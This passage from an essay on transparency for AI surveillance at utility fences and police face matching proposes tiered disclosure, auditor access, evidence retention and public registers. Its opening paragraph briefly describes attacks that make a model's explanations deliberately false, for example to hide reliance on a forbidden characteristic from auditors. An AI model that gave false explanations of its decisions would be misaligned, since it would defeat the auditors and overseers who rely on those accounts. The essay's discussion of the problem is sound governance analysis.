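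An explanation may also be deliberately false. A 2024 survey by Maximilian Noppel and Christian Wressnegger covers attacks that make explanations misleading, sometimes without changing the model's output. An intruder could use such an attack to send an analyst to the wrong machine. A system's owner could use one, for example, to hide the system's reliance on a characteristic the law forbids it to use. An auditor who suspects this needs access to the model itself, because further explanations from the same source could also be false.

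### Different accounts for different people

An alternative to full disclosure is to give each group only the information it needs. A utility with cameras along its fence might do this as follows.

| Recipient | What they would see |
|---|---|
| Courts, regulators and auditors | Complete logs, images, test results and the model, under a duty of confidentiality |
| Guards and analysts | The footage, the reason for the alert and what to check |
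| The person detained | What the system claimed, the data held about them, who decided to detain them and why, and how to appeal |
| The public | Where the utility uses the system and for what purpose, how often it is wrong, and what happens after alerts |

For example, a man detained for loitering at the fence could see the footage of himself. The ninety-second limit would stay confidential unless a court thought he needed to know it, perhaps because he claimed to have been there for only twenty seconds.

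This arrangement depends on auditors being able to get the information they need. In South Wales, the police didn't have that information because the manufacturer had kept it. A city should therefore write access for auditors into the contract before it buys a system. Auditors also need the time and expertise to use that access, which is why the commissioner's question about resources matters.

The third row has a different weakness, because the person detained can't tell whether the account is true. Dun & Bradstreet's customer received information that apparently contradicted her actual assessment. An auditor could address this by comparing a random sample of the explanations a utility has sent with the logs. Checking even 50 a year would probably expose a utility that routinely sent a misleading form letter.

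The evidence also has to be kept until someone asks for it. Deleting the images behind a face match within a day protects people the police never approached, but it deprives anyone they stopped of the best means of proving a mistake. The police could continue to delete everyone else's data but save the two images whenever officers act on a match, and tell the person how long they have to request a review. According to a Metropolitan Police leaflet, the force keeps biometric data after an alert only where there is "a policing need". The possibility of a complaint should also count as a reason to keep it.

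Public registers are the usual proposal for the last row. In 2020, Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers describing the purpose and data of each AI system they use. The early entries mostly covered ordinary services, such as Helsinki's chatbots and Amsterdam's automated parking checks, so they offered little precedent for a system that monitors a substation. Such entries describe a system in general, and they have to be kept up to date because a description written before a new model or camera network is introduced may mislead people.

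For security systems, London's deployment record is a better model than a general description. It lists results after each use, including the mistakes, and reveals almost nothing that would help someone avoid detection. A utility could leave out camera positions and publish similar figures for its fence cameras every three months: the number of alerts, how many were false, how many people guards detained and how many of them complained. A record of intrusion alerts would need more care, because an attacker might infer from a sudden drop to zero that the detector had stopped working. A yearly total would avoid that.
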